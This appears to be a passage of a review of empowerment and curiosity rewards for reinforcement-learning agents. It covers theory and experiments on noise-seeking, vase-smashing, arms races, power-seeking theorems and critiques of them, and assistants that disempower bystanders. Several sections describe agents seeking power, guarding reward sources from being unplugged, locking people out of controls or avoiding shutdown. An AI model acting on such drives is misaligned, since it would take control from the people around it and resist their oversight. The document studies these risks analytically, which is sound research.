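
The choice between the two rewards also determines whether the agent breaks fragile objects. Suppose an agent can stand still, take three other harmless actions, or smash a vase, and each of these five actions has a distinguishable result. Once the vase is broken, the smashing action has the same result as standing still. An agent rewarded for the empowerment of its current state never smashes the vase, because doing so would reduce the number of possible results from five to four, and its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.

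An agent rewarded for effective empowerment eventually smashes the vase. With a discount factor of 0.99, its best policy takes the fifth action, which breaks the vase, about once in 43 steps. An action that rare earns 5.4 bits. Losing the vase reduces future reward by about 3.4 bits, which leaves 2.0, the same as for each harmless action. Since the reward for an action grows without limit as the action gets rarer, no finite loss of future reward makes its best probability zero. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, still breaks the vase after 244 steps on average.

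Some objectives go further and reward chance as well. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which Kiefer compares with empowerment, the reward at each step is

α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

so with a positive β the agent gains from the unpredictability that empowerment subtracts. With both weights at 1, the random eight-button screen would be worth 6 bits a press and the reliable one 3. Kiefer suggests that what keeps such an agent in check is its interest in the long run, since death or any other dead end would put a stop to variety.

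### Switches, notebooks and loud actions

Belikov uses toy worlds to derive several cases in which a reward for control leads to useless behaviour. The derivations have no experimental support yet, so they describe what a good maximiser would do, but not how often training would produce one.

The switch with many settings is the simplest case, and Belikov compares its appeal to a computer game's. A switch with 64 settings gives the agent 6 bits of empowerment per flip, three times as much as the middle of the grid. The agent never gets bored with the switch, because the reward is highest once it has nothing left to learn about it.

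Belikov thinks that every information-based reward has this problem and that no change to the agent is likely to solve it. He hopes the environment can solve it, either through limited energy or through other agents who disturb the toy, compete for it or change the conditions around it. He concedes that other agents will not help if they are predictable or if each keeps to its own toy. The heating dial suggests that they may also fail to help if the agent can keep them away from its toy, because it may get more reward by doing that than by leaving the toy alone.

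Whether random scribbling scores higher than an accurate record depends on when the formula measures unpredictability. Suppose that at each of k steps a dealer lays a red or black card on the table, and a robot writes one of two symbols in its notebook. If the formula measures how unpredictable the symbols were at the start of the game, an accurate record of the colours scores k bits, the same as random scribbling. If it measures how unpredictable each symbol is after the robot has seen the card, the accurate record scores nothing, while scribbling still scores k bits. If the robot has no notebook and the dealer removes the cards, each copied action even lowers the score by 1 bit. Belikov finds the first measure intractable in all but the simplest cases, so the more convenient measure favours gibberish. An agent that can edit the pixels of a picture has a similar incentive, and may produce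 something that looks like static.

Physical force raises a different problem. Suppose the next state is the agent's action plus some noise, both with a bell-shaped distribution, and write σ for the typical size of the action and N for that of the noise. Effective empowerment is then

½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²)

An action carries 0.5 bits of information when it is as large as the noise, about 3.3 bits when it is ten times as large and about 6.6 bits when it is a hundred times as large. Because this amount has no maximum, the policy learns to take larger actions. Belikov suggests capping the range of actions. He also suggests adding some noise to the actions or observations, because without noise even small actions carry unlimited information.

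The same formula implies an arms race when two agents push on the same object, because each agent's actions are noise to the other. If they push equally hard and there is little other noise, each has about 0.5 bits of empowerment. An agent that pushes ten times harder raises its own empowerment to 3.3 bits and cuts the other's to less than 0.01. If the other agent responds in kind, both return to 0.5 bits, but each is now pushing on the object ten times as hard as at the start.

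Agents can also earn reward by exchanging meaningless messages. In Belikov's example, one agent sends a random message and the other replies by a fixed rule, such as repeating it, and then they swap roles. Because the sender can choose any message and predict the reply, a shared vocabulary of 1,000 words gives it about 10 bits of empowerment per message, whether or not the words mean anything. The agents are cooperating in a sense, but they achieve nothing for anyone else. Belikov warns more generally that a group's joint empowerment does not automatically rise when each member increases its own.

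### Power as an end

In all these cases, a designer made control part of the reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideal reward-seeking agent ends up maximising empowerment even without this, so it would seek power for its own sake as well as for what power lets it achieve.

The theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeker. AIXI considers the same hypotheses as the universal knowledge-seeking agents but picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer could run it. A later design, Self-AIXI, avoids the search through all futures by predicting its own behaviour. Here ζ denotes that prediction and π* denotes the optimal policy.

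Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that uses a learned guess about which actions led to an outcome, much like the model q in Belikov's reward. Hayashi and Takahashi identify that guess with ζ and derive

variational empowerment = I − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ)

where I is the information that actions carry into the future and the sum runs over the steps ahead. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the KL terms shrink to zero, so variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment. They extend the worry to agents with apparently benign aims, such as an AI scientist that pursues truth out of pure curiosity.

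That conclusion does not follow from the derivation. When the KL terms vanish, the estimate of I becomes accurate, but I itself need not grow. The cheese-loving agent is a counterexample because it could follow the best policy and predict itself perfectly while its actions carried no information. If I stands for the capacity of the current state, learning a better policy cannot change it. Hayashi and Takahashi also rely on a proof that Self-AIXI's performance converges to that of AIXI. If its behaviour also converges, the added term no longer affects what the agent does, and any power it seeks is again for the sake of reward.

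When two regions offer the same reward, an agent that seeks only reward is indifferent between them, while an agent with an empowerment bonus prefers the one with more options. This preference comes from the bonus, which someone has to add to the agent's objective.

### Power as a means

The best-known formal case for power-seeking needs no such bonus. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function R and define

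POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

where V*_R(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent with goal R can expect from state s, and E averages over goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for simply being in s. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

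The theorems compare how many goals favour one set of options over another. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, then among all the ways to reshuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its long-run average reward. If the four rewards are all different, shutdown has the highest in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other 18. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a bound of three quarters for a toy world of this kind, where the original theorem guaranteed only half.

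Under this theory, seeking power can discourage an agent from breaking things. Turner and colleagues point out that breaking a vase immediately would reduce the agent's options, so most goals favour leaving it intact for the moment. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they have not proved this and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

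### Which criticisms apply when control is the reward

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind do not support fears of catastrophe. He objects, among other things, that we can learn little about a particular agent by counting reshuffled goals. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have kept it running. Similarly, there are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her across the road was lucky not to rob her.

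This objection doesn't apply to an agent rewarded for control, because there is no unknown goal to average over. But an agent's goal can differ from its reward. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Training on empowerment might likewise produce an agent that seeks switches rather than control.

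Thorstad also points out that finding something useful is different from pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things. Whether other values would restrain an empowerment-seeker depends on how heavily its reward weights them against empowerment. Locking the housemate out of the heating gains the agent about 1.55 bits per step. With an intrinsic weight η of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 15.5 units of task reward in total, so a one-off penalty of 10 would not stop it. If control is the only reward, the agent has no other values to restrain it.

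Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, each one step from every other, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would now lead the agent to enter, so the danger would have an easy fix. If defenders of the theorems reply that a clever agent would see that these states are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

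That reply does not work for an empowerment-seeker, because its reward does count distinguishable states and ignores their value. A Dreamland with 1,024 states gives the agent 10 bits per step, so it is a larger version of Belikov's switch. A designer might use a toy like this to keep an agent busy. But unless the toy is sealed off, as Dreamland is, the agent has a reason to guard it, because anyone who unplugs it takes away all 10 bits.

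Thorstad's broadest objection is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity. Much of that gap remains even when agents are rewarded for control. Empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so doubling them adds just 1 bit. An agent with 10 bits per step would gamble them for 11 only if the risk of losing everything was below about 9%. However, it would accept a risk of up to about 50% for a million outcomes (about 20 bits), so the formula discourages small grabs for power more than very large ones. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. This gives an empowerment-seeker a reason to keep people around but not to leave them free, as the example of the obedient housemate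 shows.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power as a means to other goals. He models choices as decision trees and says that one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from it. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position whose range strictly includes that of the alternative, and almost certain to choose it if the range is wider in every direction.

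But many positions cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that wants only to bring one about prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals. He concludes that the argument that agents will seek power has the most predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may have little in a world of many competing powers.

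This limit disappears when control is the reward. Empowerment is a number, so it ranks every pair of positions. Being able to rule out an outcome, for example, gives 0.42 bits, while being able to favour one gives 0.21. The ranking depends on what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues found that in a standard software version of their maze, where observations also include the agent's position, empowerment is at its maximum from the start and the cue does not increase it.

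Tarsney shows that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's, but leaves open when it does. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power at no one else's expense. The friends can all have full potential empowerment at once, but not full effective empowerment. If there are eight possible pizzas and the friends choose independently, their effective empowerments over a single order can add up to at most 3 bits, so if one friend has all 3, the others have none.

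## Experiments with curious agents in games and simulators

In theory, an agent rewarded for surprise ends up wherever entropy is highest, but the proof assumes a perfect world model and a perfect maximiser, and trained agents meet neither condition. Researchers have trained agents in video games and small simulated worlds to find out whether real ones get stuck on noise or cause other trouble. Some researchers added a source of noise on purpose, while others came across odd behaviour by accident. The accidental findings are better evidence that the problem could arise where nobody is looking for it.

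### Fifty-four environments and no score

In August 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure what the agents had learned. They also received no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent that only tries to stay alive gets a high score.

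The reward was the squared error of the agent's prediction of the next screen. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error, so the better agents predicted a condensed description of the screen. One kind of description came from a neural network with fixed random weights. Another came from a network that learned to infer from two successive screens which action the agent had taken. These "inverse dynamics features" keep what the agent can influence, and the training does little to preserve anything else, so they should filter out some noise.

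Agents with inverse dynamics features collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, but some agents did much better than it. In Mario, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

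Curiosity can lead agents to score points in Breakout, because the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks more of them out. When an agent runs out of lives, the bricks return to their starting pattern, which it has seen many times. Dying therefore earns little curiosity reward, and the agents learned to avoid it. This self-preservation is fragile because an agent with this reward avoids death only if it can predict what comes afterwards better than what would happen if it stayed alive.

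Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the result depends on the games as much as on the reward. Hospitals and power stations are not designed so that the most surprising action is usually the right one. Even in some Atari games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play, and in a few they seemed to be minimising the score.

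But these were failures to play well. As for disorder, Burda and colleagues saw no agent in these games become fixated on noise.

In one experiment, curious agents played both sides of Pong, so neither had any reason to win. Their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agents, whose learned behaviour then collapsed.

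The breakdown was an unplanned side effect, so it counts as disturbance of the surroundings. There is no evidence that the players were seeking the flashing colours. They had learned to keep a ball in play, which is orderly behaviour, and they did it for longer than the software could handle. An agent playing ordinary Pong showed a milder version of the same habit. Its games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, so it was seeking bounces instead of points.

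*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes training curious agents on Game Boy games in successive generations, with the second generation rewarded only for finding states that the first had missed. The stretches of play that ended in something very new regularly contained moves that exploited a special rule of the game, including some moves that a separate agent, built to play the games, did not know about or could not perform consistently.

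### A television with a remote control

The games had not shown the noisy-TV problem, so Burda and colleagues set up a 3D maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and gets a single reward for reaching the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal, but agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

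The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, at least with the weight this experiment gave to curiosity.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* points out that a television may already be on when the agent finds it, or the agent may turn it on. Inverse dynamics features offer some protection in the first case, because static that flickers regardless of what the agent does contains no clue to its last action. But when the agent changes the channel with the remote control, the new picture reveals that it has just pressed the button, so training encourages the features to encode the change. The maze shows an agent producing randomness as well as seeking it. It can't show how common this behaviour is, because the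 experimenters designed the trap to catch this kind of agent.

### Traps that nobody set

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a trap of this kind in the unmodified Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Leaving a maze by the side of the screen and returning resets the banks to random positions. The player can also drop dynamite, and the agent could not predict when it would explode.

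An agent rewarded only for prediction error learned to drive in and out of a maze over and over while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because a bank sometimes appeared right under its car, but it covered much less of the maze. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the noise from the reward, the agent covered more of the maze and scored fewer points. Since they changed only the reward, this is good evidence that noise had caused the repeated driving in and out.

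In Bank Heist, as in the television experiment, the agent triggered random events, but here they were already part of the game. This also makes the results from the 54 environments less reassuring. Curious agents beat random play in most Atari games, but if an agent can score well because it is stuck in a loop of random events, some of those agents may have been stuck too.

Burda and colleagues reported a second accidental trap in October 2018, when they introduced random network distillation, a novelty bonus designed to be less sensitive to noise. For comparison, they also trained agents that were rewarded for ordinary prediction error. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, a standard precaution against agents that memorise a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

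This happens because an agent near the edge of a room can't predict whether one more step will take it across. That uncertainty is at most one bit, but changing rooms alters the whole screen, and squared error grows with the size of the change. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!. The researchers had added the randomness deliberately, though not as a trap, and the agent only sought it out and walked back and forth.

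The same curiosity bonus can help an agent succeed in one game and cause it to get stuck in another. In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error agent averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. In Venture, the prediction-error agent averaged 1,712 points and the agent without a bonus scored nothing.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) report that an agent given a bonus for prediction error learned to keep firing its weapon until it ran out of ammunition, "creating interesting pictures for itself". The agent was in DMLab, a 3D simulator that gives each maze a new layout and new wall textures. Its task was to find a goal as many times as possible in two minutes, and firing did not help. Firing is one of the nine standard actions, and the researchers stress that they had not searched for a set of actions that would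 break the agent.

The firing became even more prominent when they removed the goal reward. They then measured how much of the maze each agent covered, averaging over 30 training runs:

| Agent | Area covered, firing allowed | Area covered, no firing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error bonus | 72 | 87 |
| No reward of any kind | 191 | 217 |
| Savinov and colleagues' bonus | 475 | 492 |

The prediction-error agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no objective. It explored reasonably well at first, but its coverage peaked early in training and then declined.

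Taking the weapon away made little difference. From the videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the unarmed agent lingered near walls with varied textures because a small movement close to a wall changes the view the most. So the agent was seeking whatever produced the largest prediction errors with the least effort, and firing was only one way to get them.

The third agent in the table earned a bonus only for views that would take several steps to reach from those it remembered. Firing changed the view by only one step, so it earned no bonus, and this agent did not develop the habit. Since the agents differed only in the bonus, the comparison shows that the prediction-error reward caused the firing. Of all these accidental cases, this one comes closest to what people fear from a curious machine, because the agent produced unpredictable events by firing, a destructive action that used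 up a limited supply of shots. However, the maze contained nobody to shoot at, and the experiment did not measure damage.

### Dancing with skulls

Random network distillation rewards an agent for reaching screens unlike those it has seen before. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that had this bonus as well as the game score often settled into playing with dangerous objects once they had collected all the points they knew how to get reliably. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

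Their tentative explanation is that dangerous positions are hard to reach and survive in, so they are rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones and may stay novel for longer. In one game, the bonus jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or lost a life, which fits this explanation.

The way the researchers counted the novelty bonus may also have contributed. They let it carry on across a "game over" because an agent whose future reward drops to zero at death might become too cautious. They argue that dying matters to a human player mainly because the early part has to be played again. An agent trained this way avoids death when the restart is dull, but it has no particular reason to keep a safe distance from a skull.

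This behaviour does not fit neatly under any of the four kinds of disorder. The agents sought rare events more than random ones, the hazards were already part of the game, and the agents risked only their own lives. Nobody had built the behaviour in. It would count as a side effect if it endangered others. The evidence comes from watching agents play, with no figures for how often they danced or how often they died doing it.

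### A reward for making a difference

Prediction error leads to disturbance indirectly, when disturbing something happens to be surprising. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, tested a reward that pays for change itself. RIDE stands for "rewarding impact-driven exploration", and its formula is

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

where φ(s) is a learned description of the state, much like inverse dynamics features, and N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode. The numerator measures how far the agent's action changed the described state. The denominator is there to stop the agent from shuttling between two very different states to collect the same reward again and again.

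The researchers tested the impact reward, RIDE, in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls, where the layout changes every time. In one task, they measured the average reward for each type of action over 100 episodes. Opening a door earned 0.049, moving forward 0.018 and turning 0.007. Under a prediction-error reward, the same actions earned nearly equal amounts, between 0.0052 and 0.0056. The other bonuses shrank to very low values early in training, while RIDE still gave larger rewards after 100 million frames.

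RIDE worked very well as a way of exploring. In ten-room mazes with no task reward, agents trained on RIDE got through every room within an episode, while agents trained on prediction error got only as far as the second. RIDE also coped with a noisy television, in this case a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a certain action. The prediction-error agent was drawn to the ball and performed worse.

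An agent can be robust to noise and still have a strong incentive to interfere with its surroundings. Here the experimenters built that incentive into the reward rather than the world. Opening a door and smashing it earn the same reward if they change the description of the state equally. Dividing the reward by the square root of the visit count weakens the incentive but does not remove it. If an agent keeps making the same change, its hundredth visit to the resulting state still earns a tenth of what the first did, and the hundred visits together earn about 18.6 times as much as the first alone. The count resets with each new episode.

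But the experiment does not show that the agents did any harm. A grid of doors and keys contains little that an agent could damage, and the tasks required opening doors. The averages also measure how much reward each action earned, not how often the agents chose it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel recommend work on algorithms that can distinguish desirable from undesirable impact.

### Newer tests

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several curiosity rewards, including visit counts and random network distillation, in a clean version of the noisy-TV problem. The world is a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell shows the agent a picture. The agent can learn the pictures in one half of the grid, while those in the other half keep changing at random. It starts on the noisy side of the boundary, and its movements always work as intended, so it can leave the noise at any time. An agent that stays there is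 therefore seeking randomness, though the experimenters had made half of its world noise.

A curious agent can be distracted and still complete its task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared two agents in a small grid world with an added room containing a noisy television. One agent used random network distillation, and the other was trained to reach a single given goal. The first spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the television room as the second, and continued to do so after it had found the goal. Yet the television reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

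*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), by contrast, reports no harm from noise. It tests an agent whose reward draws it towards places where what happens later seems improbable. In a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a noisy region, the agent still visited every cell. This is a useful counterexample, but coverage is a weak test because an agent can visit every cell and still spend far too long in the noisy region. In the goal-reaching experiment, the agent that lingered in the television room had the higher coverage, 0.91 against 0.36, partly because the count included states that differed only in the noise.

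One result is harder to reconcile with the theory that agents rewarded for information gain lose interest in noise once they understand it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) describes a grid world with lava that kills the agent next to slippery ice, where movements have random results. Over 10,000 steps, an agent seeking information gain discovered more of the world than agents with other rewards, but it often died by sliding off the ice into the lava.

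This agent learned its world from simple counts, and its deaths are consistent with the theory. It can learn what a reliable floor tile does in one try, but it needs many tries to learn the probabilities on a patch of ice, so it keeps earning reward from the ice for longer. The attraction should fade eventually, but the agent can die before then.

The same study also used Dreamer, an agent that learns its own compressed model of the world from images. When rewarded for information gain in a harmless world with randomly moving walls, Dreamer fixated on the walls, stayed near its starting point and hardly ever reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often fails to distinguish what an agent can learn from what it can't.

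The formula used for Dreamer suggests a narrower explanation. It compares the agent's belief about the current state before and after it sees the latest image. This measures what the agent learns about where the walls are now, not about the rules by which they move, so the reward never runs out, just as each throw of a die gives a new result to learn. The result is therefore a warning about an easily computed approximation and does not contradict the theorems about information gain. It is still a practical problem, because people who build agents have to use approximations.

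Dreamer with a novelty reward failed in a different way. Its internal description of the world kept changing slightly, even when little had happened, and each change looked like a new state. The agent could therefore earn its reward without exploring, and it explored very little. Mantiuk and colleagues had built in the ice, the lava and the moving walls, but they had not planned this distraction, which was inside the agent. This agent probably disturbed the world less than any other in this section.

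### People in a random environment

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people, like some crude algorithms, are drawn to noise. They recruited 63 volunteers and analysed data from 57. Each participant saw an image with three discs below it and clicked a disc to move to another image. The task was to reach any one of three goal images five times. The goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, which participants knew from the start.

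A hidden map of 61 states lay behind the images. Six states formed a path to the goals, and wrong turns led to two dead ends that sent participants back to the start of the path. At the fourth state, one disc led into a set of 50 states. In each of these, two of the three discs moved the participant to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path. To make sure everyone fell into this trap once, the experimenters set the first disc each participant chose at the fourth state to lead there.

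They also arranged that, in practice, everyone would reach the same goal every time. The goal was worth 2 francs for 21 participants, 3 for 19 and 4 for 17. Participants had good reason to look for a better goal if theirs was worth 2 francs, but none if it was worth 4.

In the first round, participants learned to avoid the dead ends but were drawn to the random part. They spent about 14 percentage points more of their time there in the second half of the round than in the first (95% confidence interval 7 to 20). In later rounds, people whose goal was worth less searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random part. Both correlations were about −0.5, with confidence intervals of −0.67 to −0.27 and −0.70 to −0.32. The 2-franc group showed no sign of giving up, as its searches were about as long in the last round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going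 back to the random part, although they had nothing to gain from it.

When the experimenters asked them afterwards to draw a map, 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole path from the dead ends to the last state before the goal, so they weren't simply lost.

The experimenters excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, which they took as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. If they were absorbed in exploring, excluding them understates how far people wander without an incentive and overstates the link with the value of the goal.

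Modirshanechi and colleagues also compared the participants' choices with those of simulated agents. A novelty reward described most participants' choices better than surprise or information gain did. It predicted over 60% of choices in the last round, compared with a third for random guessing. The researchers call the model a summary of the data, not a proven account of how people think.

A preference for novelty would explain the attraction without any preference for randomness itself. Of the 58 states that were not goals, 50 were in the random part, so an agent that tried to visit all 58 equally often would spend about 86% of its time there. People seem to have been drawn more by the supply of new pictures than by their unpredictability. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore compare the random part to switching channels or scrolling endlessly through social media, not to watching grey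 static.

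## Experiments with empowerment in worlds that agents can change or share

An agent that can dig, build or move boxes can gain empowerment by going somewhere with more options or by changing the place where it already is. If others live there too, the change may also raise or lower their control, intentionally or not.

### Stairs, tunnels and missing blocks

The 2014 study *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* placed an agent in a three-dimensional grid inspired by the digging and building game Minecraft. Each cell was empty, full of earth or occupied by the agent. The agent could carry one block at a time and had twelve actions: it could step in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six adjacent cells, do nothing, or destroy the block it was carrying.

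The agent had no task, and it had nothing to learn because the researchers gave it an exact model of the world. For each possible action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from the resulting state and counted the different positions where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count, which was also the action with the highest estimated empowerment because the world was deterministic. Since the agent counted only positions, blocks affected its choices only as things to climb on or obstacles.

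Agents with three kinds of body each took 1,000 actions under an empowerment objective in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 cells, with earth in the bottom five layers. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build rough staircases to the upper levels. An agent that could fly did not need the earth, so it dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, often leaving the corners standing. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed put, since it could not have climbed out of a hole. It never dug, but its empowerment still included all the positions it could have reached by digging.

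The researchers also estimated how much empowerment each world would give an agent with a different body in the same place. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. The climber's world also happened to suit a flyer for a while, but not most of the time. A second climber, however, could have used the staircase straight away. Whether what such an agent builds helps or hinders its neighbours therefore depends partly on how similar their bodies are.

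The agent built something different when a stream of lava divided its world. It usually took a block from a safe distance, laid it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. It avoided the lava even though there was no penalty for dying, because a dead agent has no empowerment. The agent planned only one move ahead, so it didn't set out to build a bridge. It built one because picking up the block and putting it down over the lava each gave it more options.

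In another world, lava spread from one corner every five turns. The agent usually ended up on a small island, sometimes a single block where it stopped acting. In other runs it sealed itself underground and dug tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials. Every run had the same starting world and objective, so the differences came only from the random choice of which action sequences to simulate.

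These results are good evidence that a reward for control can lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings. The changes were far from random, and digging that destroyed one part of the world often made another part accessible. But the agent was alone in a deterministic world, and it did not have to learn how that world worked.

### What the agent gets control over

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, used two policies to train agents to seek empowerment without an exact model. One policy learns skills, which are ways of behaving that lead to distinguishable results. The number of skills available in a state gives a low estimate of the state's empowerment, and the other policy learns to reach states where that estimate is high.

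Agents trained with the method played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. After a billion steps, they consistently unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent trained on exploration rewards alone. They gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables, and dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, an agent learned to build a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

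In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory. If they had included its health and hunger, the agent might have learned to set these precisely, possibly by making itself less healthy. The choice of what to count also changed the behavior of a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When control over everything counted, including the ant's joints, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball and learned skills for kicking it in different directions.

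In a task with a robot gripper and three cubes, the policy that sought high-empowerment states moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills then knocked the cubes around. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering power and then spending it. The result loosely fits the vase example, where the agent broke things only when rewarded for effective empowerment. But the cubes were not fragile, so the experiment doesn't test whether the policy would have left a vase intact.

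Some odd behaviour came from poor estimates rather than from the objective. An older method for maximising empowerment sometimes made the ant kick the ball into a corner, where the ant should have had less control over it. In the task where everything counted, one version of the new method led the agent to make tiny movements that its own model could distinguish. The agent scored highly without doing anything interesting, much as Belikov predicted for worlds where small actions carry unlimited information. The examples of tools, houses and fights each come from a single training run, and no one measured damage to the surroundings.

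### When everyone seeks control

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated groups in which every agent maximised its own empowerment, whereas the agents in the experiments above had no neighbours who were also seeking it. Each agent treated the others' actions as noise. The researchers calculated an equilibrium in which no agent could gain empowerment by changing only its own mix of possible actions.

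The first experiment joined two pendulums with a tendon, so each agent's movements pulled on the other. The agents formed a dominance hierarchy when one was stronger, and cooperated when their strengths were similar. These outcomes are milder than the arms race Belikov's formula implies, but the calculation limited each agent to a fixed amount of force, so neither could gain empowerment just by pushing harder.

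The other simulation was a flock of 125 agents, each affected by its neighbours. In the standard flocking model, the agents end up heading the same way, but agents seeking their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a single, aligned flock. They attribute part of the difference to what each agent could sense.

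A society of empowerment-seekers can evidently be quite orderly and still have winners and losers. However, the model leaves out a good deal. It treats actions as small disturbances to a system that would otherwise run by itself, and each agent chooses its move as if the others would do nothing.

Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic agent, which maximises the empowerment of one other named agent. This is a natural objective for an assistant, but it doesn't specify what should happen to everyone else.

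### An assistant, a user and a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one person in a space shared with another. Its example is an AI scheduler that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The rest of the team can no longer find a room, and the scheduler may neither detect this nor give it any weight.

Their measure adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode:

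J_B(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 𝔈_B(sₜ) ]

where π is the assistant's policy and 𝔈_B(sₜ) is the bystander's effective empowerment at step t, looking three steps ahead in the experiments. Bystander disempowerment is the amount by which J_B is lower with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant. Yang and colleagues argue that this can detect losses that existing penalties on side effects would miss. If an assistant takes over all the work of moving a bystander around, the bystander may reach the same places as before but no longer have any say in which.

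The reference assistant in the experiments acts at random rather than doing nothing. Suppose a box traps the bystander in a corner. A random assistant will sometimes move the box by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander. It would not count as disempowering if the reference assistant did nothing.

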